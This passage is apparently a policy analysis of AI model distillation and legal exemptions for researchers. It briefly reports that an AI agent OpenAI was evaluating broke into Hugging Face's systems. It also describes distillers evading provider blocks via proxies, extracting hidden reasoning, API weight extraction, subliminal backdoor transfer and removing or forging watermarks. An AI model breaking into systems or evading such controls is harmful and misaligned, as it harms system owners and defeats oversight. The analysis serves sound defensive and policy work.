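Copiers have also learnt to make their accounts harder to connect. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, which describes the agencies' September advisory, lists several routes that the Chinese companies used: the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, third-party aggregators and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the companies switched automatically to another. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that some of these intermediaries jumble the metadata that would identify users. An honest researcher who uses the same aggregator then becomes part of the same suspicious traffic. A company that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime did, needs no account of its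 own that the provider could examine.

### Timing against another model's development

Anthropic found timing useful in the MiniMax case because the campaign's dates fitted MiniMax's public product roadmap. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day of its release also stands out.

Testers also rush to new models. Evaluation groups want results while people are deciding whether to use a model, and the natural way to get them is to rerun existing prompts on the new version. In the provider's records, a sudden switch to the new model with the same prompts would look much like MiniMax's.

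The bills mention a more specific sign, a correlation with the development of *another* model, but AI companies are nearly always developing one. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and investigators count any burst of queries in the six weeks before a release. Nearly half of all bursts would fit by chance. The same could happen to a university that trains small models for its own research. The correlation is much stronger evidence if the new model is good at exactly what the queries covered, or if the collection stops when training begins. Investigators would usually need information from inside the company to know when training began.

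### How companies detect distillation

Anthropic uses classifiers, which separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, and what it calls behavioural fingerprinting. One detector flags prompts meant to make Claude write out its reasoning, and another flags groups of accounts acting together. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to companies by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and sometimes other companies had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

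This evidence mostly shows who was behind the accounts. Once Anthropic knew that a competing developer was behind thousands of fraudulent accounts, it could easily guess the purpose. Identifying the developer was the most successful part of Anthropic's investigation, but that step would not help investigators with a company that applies openly for research access, because the company gives its name when it applies. They would still have to find out what the company was doing with the answers.

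OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to look for users who score a model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. People also do all of these things in ordinary evaluations. Researchers often have one model grade another's work because human graders are slow and expensive.

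In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that went back to the first week of July. The operators had manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". That careful wording fits what a provider can know, since OpenAI saw people extract the reasoning. The university group would want the same hidden text and might try similar tricks to get it.

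Academic researchers were working on detection before chatbots were common. In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, a method for detecting attempts to extract image classifiers. It measures how much each new query from a customer differs from that customer's earlier ones. These differences follow a predictable distribution in ordinary use, but the extraction methods of the time used artificial images that disturbed it, which triggered an alarm. PRADA detected every earlier attack the researchers tried, with no false alarms.

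PRADA's result is less reassuring for language models. The method needs a history for each customer, so a copier can weaken it by spreading queries over many accounts. A distiller can also ask ordinary questions, which have a normal distribution. Red-teamers, by contrast, deliberately send strange prompts, so a detector of unusual queries might flag them before it flags a distiller.

### Published error rates

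Companies rarely publish error rates for detecting distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. These figures measure only what distillers lost, and a company could achieve the same reduction by hiding the reasoning from everyone, including honest testers.

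Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, the figure that matters for testers. It adds that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests that its classifiers block, even though the customer gets no answer.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request is very different from a rate of 0.1% per account. If one request in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, and the alarms occur at random, the university group has about a 63% chance of triggering at least one with its thousand questions. The 125,000-request agent evaluation would trigger about 125.

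False alarms probably aren't random, since people whose requests resemble distillation are most likely to trigger them. Suppose researchers account for 1% of requests and receive all the false alarms. An overall false alarm rate of 0.1% would then mean that the classifiers blocked a tenth of research requests. The real figure is probably lower, but an average over all of Claude's customers can't show how much lower, so evaluators would need a separate error rate.

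### Ten copiers among 10,000 researchers

Even an accurate detector flags mostly honest accounts when copiers are rare. Suppose that 10,000 accounts claim a research exemption and 10 of them belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest researchers would flag nine or ten copiers and about 100 of the 9,990 honest accounts. Fewer than one in ten flagged accounts would belong to a copier.

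The result depends on the error rates and on how common copiers are:

| Copiers among 10,000 accounts | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Copiers caught | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 90 | 91% |

If Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.1% held for research accounts, about half the accusations would be right. That is enough to justify asking the account holder questions, but a poor basis for a public list or sanctions. For nine in ten accusations to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 10,000.

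The last row is closer to the case of a provider examining a proxy network full of accounts paid for with stolen cards. Copiers are common there, so the same detector that does badly among researchers does well. Success against fraudulent accounts may therefore not show that detection would work inside a research programme. The detector would do better in the programme if copiers moved into it in large numbers.

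Requiring two signs instead of one helps much less when the signs tend to occur together, as volume and concentration do in large evaluations. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about nine copiers and one honest researcher would fail both. But if half of the 100 honest researchers whom the first test wrongly flagged also failed the second, about 50 would be accused along with the nine copiers, and only about 15% of the accusations would be right. The bills' list has this weakness because one big study can produce several of its signs at once.

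Numbers like these are small enough for human review. A provider could write to 109 account holders and ask what they were doing, and most of the honest ones could answer in an afternoon. The harm comes when a provider acts before asking, for example by automatically closing accounts in the middle of a study.

### When honest users get blocked

The best recent case comes from computer security. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with commercial models, the providers' safety guardrails blocked them, so they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a post by disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers.

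The guardrails in that case were filters against hacking, not distillation detectors, but the mistake was of the same kind. The responders' requests looked like an attacker's, and the filters could not take into account that the responders were investigating an attack on their own systems.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, acknowledges this difficulty in its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, NIST AI 800-1. The guidance says that using a model to write software, draft emails or probe systems "may not be easily distinguished" as research or as misuse "without additional context", and that monitoring user accounts may run into the same difficulty. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not published a final version by late August 2026.

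NIST was writing about cyberattacks, and distillation is probably harder to recognise, because a distiller's requests can be as ordinary as maths problems, while some requests for help with hacking are alarming in themselves. The "additional context" would have to come from outside the usage records, such as from a research plan or evidence of where the answers went.

A false alarm can also damage research if the provider alters its answers instead of blocking the tester. The September advisory describes attempts by the Chinese companies to find out whether providers had altered a model's behaviour to frustrate extraction. Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. A tester who was wrongly suspected and given altered answers might publish findings about a model that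 other customers never see, whereas a tester whose account is closed at least knows that something has gone wrong.

### Testing the detectors first

Both bills order a study of the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to detect model extraction. The study is part of the assessment that names the attackers, due within 180 days of the law taking effect, so officials would be naming companies while still finding out how reliable the methods are. Under the BLADE Act, the Commerce Department would have until day 210 both to publish best practices for detection and to put the companies it had named on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

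The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill introduced in October, would require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from sharing among developers of open models, CyberScoop reports. NIST would then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks by groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

NIST could make those standards more useful to testers by collecting usage records from known evaluations and known distillation campaigns, with the permission of the people involved. It could then measure how often each detector mistakes one for the other. H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act would already have officials consult academic experts as well as the AI companies, and evaluators could supply records of real evaluations. The results would hold only for a while, because copiers would adjust their queries, but officials would have an estimate of how often a detector wrongly flags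 researchers before they used it to accuse one.

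## Limits on what a researcher may extract, keep and train on

Usage records rarely show what someone plans to do with a model's answers, so an exemption can limit how many answers people take and what they do with them afterwards, rather than depend on intent. Security researchers already follow a similar norm. Someone who finds a security hole in a hospital's patient database should open one record, preferably their own, and then stop. One record proves the hole exists, and opening more would only hurt patients.

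The harm-avoidance clause in the Librarian's exemption reflects this norm but fits AI models badly. It covers harm that the testing itself does to individuals or the public. A copier's queries don't crash the system or expose anyone's records, and the copier has often paid for them. The harm comes later, when someone trains a model on the collected answers, and no single answer causes it. An AI version of the clause would have to name that harm. It could forbid researchers to collect more answers than their finding requires, or to use the answers to transfer the model's abilities to another model.

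### How many answers a finding needs

A hole in a database either exists or doesn't, so one example settles the question. Many findings about AI models are rates, which take many examples to measure. In the university group's study, the reasoning failed to support the answer in 140 of 1,000 cases, or 14%. A study that expects a rate p and wants a 95% margin of error m needs about p(1 − p)(1.96/m)² examples. For a rate of 14%, the formula gives:

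| Margin of error | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 185 |
| 2 points | 1,156 |
| 1 point | 4,625 |
| Half a point | About 18,500 |
| A fifth of a point | About 116,000 |

The group's thousand rows give a margin of about 2.2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many rows, so "no more than necessary" means little until someone decides how precise the result has to be. A copier who wants 18,500 worked answers could claim to need a margin of half a point, though hardly anyone would treat a model that fails 14% of the time differently from one that fails 14.5% of the time. A rule could therefore require researchers to state beforehand what precision they want and what depends on it.

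For tests that look for rare failures, a limit on what researchers keep makes more sense than a limit on what they collect, because most answers are short refusals. The university group could also keep less. If it saved its 140 faulty rows in full, and only the question and grade for the other 860, a rival who got the file would have far fewer worked answers than the 817 the Shanghai team trained on. But nobody could then check whether the graders had missed faults among the 860.

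### The Carlini case

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could recover the weights of the last layer of some closed models by querying the API. Nobody had previously obtained such precise information about a commercial language model from outside. The paper also documents the limits the team followed.

The researchers tested their method on five OpenAI models, the only commercial models for which they could get permission in advance. They recovered the whole layer from two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For the other three, including two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they took only one number, the layer's width. They then estimated what the rest would have cost, which was $2,000 for one GPT-3.5 version and $8,000 for the other. A note in their results gives the reason for stopping: "to preserve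 security of the weights". (Their text is looser and says that the attack on the whole layer worked on all five.)

OpenAI confirmed the widths were correct. The researchers published them for the three models OpenAI had since retired, withheld them for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request, and deleted all the data from the attack. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google and OpenAI then changed their APIs before the paper came out. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the changes made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic was never vulnerable, because it had not offered the setting the attack relied on.

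A purpose test would have worked badly for this team. Nine of its 14 members worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and a layer's width often indicates the size of the whole model, which OpenAI kept secret. The team's limits on what it took protected OpenAI better than any statement of purpose could have. Deletion gave only part of that protection, because the researchers could not have memorised a layer of weights but could still remember its width, which is a single number.

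Even a generous cap of 100,000 queries would have stopped the study, because finding the width of each GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million. A large distillation campaign uses as many, but the study's queries returned almost no text, so they would have been useless for training a student model.

The researchers could stop early partly because OpenAI confirmed their number. Someone testing without the owner's help has no such confirmation and may have to extract more to prove the same point. A strict stopping rule is therefore hardest on these testers, unless a public body that knows the true figure can confirm it for them.

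### Where a test of weight security should stop

A test of weight security checks whether an intruder or insider could copy the weights file out of a company's systems. The tester doesn't need the real file, because the company can put a dummy file of random numbers behind the same protections and hide a short code in it. A tester who reports the code has proved that they could have reached the weights, and can stop there.

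Some tests have to go beyond reaching a file, because getting it out is a separate problem. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and the company will want to know whether its alarms would go off in that time. CertiK gave a similar reason for withdrawing nearly $3 million from Kraken. A tester can check the alarms without putting the weights at risk by sending out a dummy file of the same size.

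Uninvited testers have no dummy file, so they could stop once they can see the real one and report its name, size and when it was last changed. Reading a small part of it as proof would be riskier, because several testers, or one tester on different days, could take different parts.

An exemption can include a flat rule that copying a model's actual weights out of the owner's systems never counts as research. The rule would exclude few honest people. Researchers who study the inner workings of a closed model do need its weights, but they need to ask for access, and a defence for having taken a copy would be a poor substitute. The rule would also simplify cases against insiders, because an employee caught with copied weights could not claim the exemption, whatever their motive.

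The rule has two weaknesses. An impostor could use a permitted test to learn how to reach the real weights, stop at the dummy file, and then come back for the weights later or sell the method to someone else. A tester could also copy the real weights and claim to have mistaken them for the dummy. The company can prevent that excuse by giving testers the dummy file's name and checksum (a short code computed from its contents) before they start.

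### Storing and sharing what researchers keep

Testing a model's behaviour leaves the researcher with a collection of its answers. Deleting them destroys the evidence for the findings, and sharing them can cause unintended harm. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an employee of one of Mistral's business partners inadvertently published an internal model that the French AI company had provided for early access.

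The US copyright exemption for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of books or films, offers a compromise between deletion and free sharing. Since 2021 it has let researchers at nonprofit universities break the digital locks on lawfully acquired e-books and films to build such collections. One researcher used it to study how films from 1980 to 2022 represent gender, race and guns. The university must protect the collection with security measures agreed with copyright owners or, if there are none, with the measures it uses for its own highly confidential information.

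At first, researchers from other universities could use a corpus only to collaborate on the original project or replicate it. In 2023 three groups, including the nonprofit Authors Alliance, asked the Librarian to let universities share their corpora for independent projects as well. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), lets researchers from other nonprofit universities log in to a corpus on the host university's servers for such projects, but they may not download, copy or distribute it.

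The U.S. Copyright Office explained the distinction in terms of risk. If the corpus stays on one server and nobody can download it, letting more people log in adds no meaningful risk of piracy. Once copies are distributed, it is unclear who has to protect them, and later recipients know less about the rules and have less reason to follow them.

A similar rule would suit the university group, which could keep its thousand rows on a server where other researchers could check the grading, leaving the rival's programmer no table to download. But a thousand text answers are much easier to take than a thousand films, since anyone who can read them on a screen can copy them. The host could reduce the risk by letting visitors run their own grading program on the server and see only the scores.

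Secure access also costs money. John Bell of Dartmouth College reported that most of a one-year grant went on setting up a system that met the exemption's rules, copying the films from disc and organising them. Other researchers said analysing a corpus remotely could be technically difficult. An independent tester without a university's support might be unable to run a secure server, while a copier posing as a tester could easily afford one. The copier would also host the collection, and rules about visitors don't restrict what the host does with it.

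Even so, the copyright exemption seems to work for universities. Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Dartmouth and elsewhere now rely on it. The Copyright Office intends to renew it.

### The dispute over security letters

The 2021 version of the exemption let copyright owners ask a university how it protected a corpus that contained their work. While the Copyright Office was considering the groups' request, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) and the Association of American Publishers (AAP) sent letters asking this to universities and researchers. The AAP complained that none of the ten institutions it contacted had confirmed having safeguards. Emory University replied that the MPA had not identified any work it owned in an Emory corpus, and the University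 of Virginia said it knew of no such corpus there.

The researchers' side called the letters intimidation. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the letters set a two-week deadline, and NTIA called their "timing, targeting, and tenor" disturbing. The film association had written to people who studied books, and the publishers to people who studied films. Some recipients had supported the proposal but did not use the exemption. Neither side had any evidence of a security breach.

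Perlmutter agreed that a two-week deadline might be unreasonable, but she gave the copyright owners most of what they wanted. Trade associations may now ask on behalf of their members, and she thought a few requests from associations would be easier to handle than hundreds or thousands from individual owners. Universities must say whether their measures come from an agreement or from their own standards. The person asking needs only a reasonable belief that the work is in the corpus, since owners can't see inside a private collection.

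An AI company with the same right to ask would be in a much stronger position than a film studio, because its record of every answer it sent would let it show a reasonable belief about every tester on its service. It could then write to all of them, or only to those who had published embarrassing results. A rule for AI testers would need to limit how often a company may ask and set a realistic deadline for replies, and sending the questions through a neutral body would be safer. Copiers could easily answer the letters, because describing a secure server reveals nothing about training.

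### Answers that are already public

Restricting what researchers publish achieves less if others publish the same material. genlabs' *OpenTraces*, a dataset on Hugging Face tagged "claude" and "distillation", contains records of AI agents at work. Visitors must agree to share their contact information to get access. PaperAgent's *How Anthropic's Claude Was Distilled at Scale and the Open‑Source DataClaw Response* describes DataClaw, a program that collects a user's own conversation logs, removes sensitive details and publishes the result on Hugging Face. Muennighoff's group also published its thousand examples.

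Since a provider's terms don't bind people who merely download published outputs, a ban on publishing ordinary outputs would make the university group less open and hardly hinder a rival. A ban makes more sense for outputs that the public can't easily get, such as a model's full hidden reasoning or answers given with relaxed safety filters, because posting them would make new material available.

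### Safety research that has to train on outputs

The simplest rule against distillation would forbid exempt researchers to train any model on the answers they collect. This would not affect researchers who only grade answers, but it would block safety research on what happens when one model learns from another, which requires training a model on another's answers.

The best example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it generate unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences. They then filter out anything unsuitable and train a student model on the rest. In the number experiments, the filter removed 23 to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*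 (2026). The student sometimes shows the same trait as the teacher.

AI companies train models on text written by other models and rely on filters to remove what they don't want. If a trait can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers, a filter that checks the text won't catch it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that in later experiments, models passed on abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

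Researchers disagree about the cause. The LoRA paper attributes the effect to the add-on training method that Hasan also used. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction works like a fixed push on the model's internal activity and that the student learns to reproduce the push. In Cloud's experiments, traits mostly did not pass between different kinds of model, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* notes a later finding that they can when the training data are ordinary language. Researchers can test these explanations only by training more students.

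A ban on training would block less of this work than one might expect. Cloud and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the student models stayed on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI lost nothing. Later researchers have worked with small open models, partly because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models. Researchers don't need an exemption where a provider's terms or an open model's licence already allow the training.

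The ban would mainly affect people who want to train an outside model on a closed model's answers. For example, an independent researcher would have to try distilling Claude to check Anthropic's claim that its safeguards sharply reduce what distillers gain. A company could easily use its terms to prevent that test.

### Narrower rules than a ban

A drafter could allow some training and limit the size of the student, its release or its commercial use. These limits would affect the main cases differently, assuming that in each one the answers came from a closed model:

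| Rule | Subliminal-learning study with a small student | Muennighoff's group | Rival company | State-backed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Stopped | Stopped | Excluded | Excluded |
| Students under 10 billion weights | Allowed | Stopped | Can make small products | Can make small models |
| No release of the student | Allowed, but harder to check | Can't publish its model | Can use the student internally | Can use the student internally |
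| No commercial use | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed if it makes no money |

A limit on size fits the existing research fairly well. The steering-vector study used students with about 4 and 7 billion weights and trained each on 10,000 examples. Muennighoff's student, with 32 billion weights, would have been too large. The limit would also prevent researchers from checking whether a result holds for the much larger models that people use.

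The size limit has to apply to every model trained on the answers, not just the student model in the study. Otherwise a company could collect 10,000 answers for a study of a tiny model and then give them to the team that trains its main model.

A ban on releasing the student model would mostly hurt honest researchers, who publish models so that others can check their work. A company can benefit from a distilled model without releasing it, for instance by using it to grade its other models. A ban on commercial use would better target rival companies, but a rival could have a university do the training. Combining a size limit with a ban on commercial use, and applying both to the teacher model's answers, would protect most of the safety research described here and leave a company little to gain unless it broke the rules.

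### Watermarks that survive training

Someone has to be able to detect a breach of these limits. A provider can't see a researcher's computers, but it may be able to examine the model the researcher trains, and a watermark in the provider's own outputs might be detectable in that model.

*From Models to Services* (2026) explains a common method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues devised. As the model writes, a secret rule uses the previous token to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list", and the model leans slightly towards green tokens. A reader notices nothing. To test a text of T tokens, someone who knows the rule counts the green ones, G, and calculates

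z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is a quarter and the text has 200 tokens. About 50 would be green by chance. If 80 are green, z is about 4.9, and a z that high would occur by chance in only a few texts per million.

A student model trained on watermarked text can also come to favor green tokens, an effect researchers call radioactivity. The bias is usually weaker in the student, so detecting it takes a longer sample. If the student chose green tokens 27% of the time instead of 25%, reaching the same z would take about 11,000 tokens, which an investigator could get in minutes from any model with a public API.

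*TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks on reasoning for maths problems and found that all three carried over clearly to a small student model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the marked text. The test required both the training text and close access to the student, because it fed the text back into the student and recorded its predictions. The owner rarely knows in advance which model a copier will train, so *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs the mark with a stand-in student. It then calculates how likely the test result would be if the suspect model had no connection to the owner's secret key.

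*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a mark can pass from a teacher model to a student that never sees the teacher's text and learns only from its scores. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way, so a no-training rule should cover scores as well as written answers. The mark was still detectable after further ordinary training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out what a good mark must do. The check should flag nearly every student trained on marked reasoning and almost none that never saw it. Marking should also barely reduce the accuracy of the teacher or the student. This would be much better for honest researchers than deliberately spoiling the answers, because their results would stay valid.

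### What a watermark can't prove

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of a Google DeepMind method that changes how the model picks among equally suitable words. The watermark is sparse in code and factual passages, which include much of what distillers want, because they often leave only one right choice. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, so a copier could have another model paraphrase the answers before training on them.

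Claude's mark also can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a conversation. If it turned up in a student model, the developer had probably used text from Claude, but that text might have come from an exempt study, a proxy service, a public dataset or web pages written with Claude's help. A provider could give each research account its own key, so that a mark could be traced to a particular study. That would help only if the researchers had not published their data, and it would end the anonymity that Anthropic now promises.

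A watermark can also produce false evidence against an innocent developer. *From Models to Services* notes that people who query a watermarked service can learn to imitate the mark as well as remove it. Someone could then plant text with the imitated mark in a competitor's training data. The provider runs the test and holds the secret key, so a court would need an independent expert to repeat the test. Publishing the key would make the mark easier to forge and remove.

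### Fingerprints and audits

An owner can fingerprint a model's weights by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The owner can then ask a suspect model the same question. This method is better suited to detecting weight theft than distillation, because copying the weights also copies the fingerprint.

Fingerprints could also help enforce a ban on commercial use. Researchers could be required to plant one in any student model they release, so that if a company later sold access to the model, anyone could check for the fingerprint. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes a version for released models whose licences restrict their use. The model's text carries a statistical mark only in one area, such as answers in French, and the mark can survive later fine-tuning and compression. A stronger mark is easier to detect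 but makes the text worse. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with detecting distillation. Most methods require the owner to watermark the teacher in advance, which can make the teacher less useful.

An auditor could check how a model was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a developer prove that training followed a stated policy without revealing the data. The paper lists attacks that remove watermarks or steal their keys, and concludes that watermarks can complement such proofs but not replace them.

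Honest researchers could offer this kind of proof or open their training logs to an auditor. A copier could do the same for the small model in its declared study, but the auditor would learn nothing about a second model that the copier trained on other computers and never mentioned.

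## Disclosure requirements

Audits depend on what researchers must disclose about their work. A disclosure requirement could require researchers to notify the developer before testing, report findings privately to the developer, report them to a public body, or publish them. American copyright rules on encryption research and security testing treat disclosure to the owner as one factor for courts to weigh, but an AI exemption could make any of these disclosures mandatory.

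In computer security, reporting a flaw is good evidence of honest intentions because criminals make money by exploiting or selling flaws, and a report usually leads to a patch that ends both. Reporting is weaker evidence that someone isn't distilling a model, because a distiller profits from the model's answers and still has them after the developer fixes the reported flaw. A rival could collect a million of Claude's answers and report one odd refusal without giving up any of them.

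### Notice before testing

Notice is the best evidence of what researchers planned, because they give it before they have any of the model's answers. The university group would tell the provider that it would send 1,000 maths and science problems from two named accounts, grade the reasoning and train no model. The provider could later compare its usage records with that plan. Notice would also weaken a company's excuse that an engineer only thought of training on the answers a month after the study, because the company would already have promised in writing not to train on them.

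The main drawback of requiring advance notice is that the developer knows about the test. It could give the researchers' accounts a more careful version of the model, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests, or close the accounts before the study began. Many people also find flaws by accident while using a model for something else, so they can't give notice beforehand.

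Someone trying to copy a model could write a convincing research plan in an afternoon. They would describe a large reasoning study, run it from the declared accounts, and do the rest of their copying through proxies. Advance notice might even help them, since a provider expecting 50,000 reasoning questions has less reason to worry when they arrive.

Researchers could instead prove the date of a plan without showing it to the developer. The Open Science Framework website lets researchers register a study plan and keep it private for up to four years. An AI tester could do the same and reveal the plan only if a developer accused them of copying. A dishonest tester could register several plans and reveal whichever one fit, so the registry would have to record how many plans each person had filed. A private plan would provide most of the benefit of notice without warning the developer.

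### A private report to the developer

A detailed flaw report can reveal more about the researcher's purpose than a bare one. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard form that identifies the system, the relevant times, the flaw and how to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's answers, they also recommend reporting how often the bad answers appear. Their post summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper that has become the main proposal for reporting AI flaws.

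Longpre and Appel want reports to include the frequency of bad answers to make them more useful to developers. This could also help to expose someone copying the model, because a frequency includes the total number of answers. If someone reports three bad answers in 1,000, the developer can check its records to see whether they collected a million. An exemption could go further and require researchers to disclose the number of queries and the accounts that sent them, and to explain what happened to the answers.

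Someone copying a model could disclose that they sent it a million varied maths problems and claim they were looking for a very rare failure. The number alone wouldn't disprove this, so the developer would have to ask whether those problems were a sensible way to look for that failure.

A duty to promptly report any technique that bypasses a developer's protections would hinder distillers, while most honest testers would report it anyway. The company that tried more than 12,000 requests to expose Claude's full reasoning needed the successful ones to keep working, and reporting them would have let Anthropic block them.

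Honest researchers often struggle to report flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. Anyone reporting a flaw that affected several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company, and there was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.

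Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects testers from the account suspensions that some have faced after reporting flaws, but testers who report anonymously can't show that they qualify for an exemption unless they keep some kind of receipt.

Some disclosure forms are short. Anthropic's form on HackerOne has five required fields and OpenAI's on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd has four, compared with 18 to 20 for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. FLARE-AI, a free tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has six and can send one report to many recipients. Such forms save honest testers a lot of work, but someone copying a model could also use them to satisfy a simple duty to report in a few minutes.

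### A report to a public body

If reports went to a public body, it would hold a dated copy that neither side controls, whereas a developer can lose a private report or deny having received it. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, so a false report would put a domestic rival's staff at some risk. The risk of prosecution would matter much less to a company in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

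CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT centre already take reports about any company's AI systems, but to get flaws fixed, not to decide who is a researcher. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* explains that since January 2026 California has had to run a channel where anyone can report a critical safety incident. A finding that a model's reasoning fails to support 14% of its answers would hardly count as such an incident. In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

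Disclosure deadlines are harder to apply to AI than to software. Belgium gives security researchers 24 hours from discovering a flaw to report it, but the university group wouldn't know its failure rate until the graders had finished, and might not be sure of it until someone had repeated the grading. A large laboratory could assign a compliance officer to determine when the 24 hours began, while an independent tester would have to work that out alone.

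A copier would send the agency the same minor flaw it sent the developer. Filing the form would satisfy the requirement unless someone at the agency read the report and asked about the other 999,999 answers the copier had collected.

### Publication

The companies accused of distillation don't fit the argument for requiring publication, which is that researchers publish what they learn and rivals hide it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released model weights for anyone to download, and the student model in Muennighoff's experiment was Alibaba's Qwen. *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in September 2025. Openness can be good for business because it attracts users and talented staff.

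Papers and weights don't necessarily show where the training data came from. In material accompanying the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek wrote that web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately. Muennighoff's group named Gemini as its source and published the examples. A publication duty would be more useful if it covered the sources of training data, because a developer that had distilled another model would have to disclose it or lie about it publicly.

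Honest researchers don't always publish their findings. Under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, may withhold details that would help someone make a dangerous weapon. It may also keep some attack prompts secret so that it can check later whether the developer has fixed the problem. Studies that find nothing wrong often go unpublished because journals and readers have little interest in them. Meanwhile, a copier who has collected a million answers from a model could meet a publication requirement with a short paper about 1,000 of them.

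### Delay and silence

Requiring researchers to disclose their findings to the developer gives the developer a chance to bury them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), what usually happens today is that a researcher emails the developer and the report disappears, or someone posts the flaw on social media to shame the company. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta and Anthropic reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power could respond to an embarrassing report by deciding that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

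A publication deadline is the usual way to stop developers from blocking disclosure. Transluce tells the developer about a security flaw first but generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait while the developer makes a real effort to fix it. It may skip advance notice for developers that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them safe harbour. An exemption could protect researchers who follow a similar timetable even if the developer objects to publication. A deadline helps less when researchers have signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for special access, and Transluce acknowledges that such agreements may prevent it from following its policy.

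The 34 authors also propose a neutral Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to all the companies affected. This matters because a flaw in one model often appears in others. FLARE-AI already does some of this routing, but it stores no reports by default, so it couldn't later confirm that someone had filed on a particular day. A neutral body that kept records could confirm the date, provided the AI companies didn't control it.

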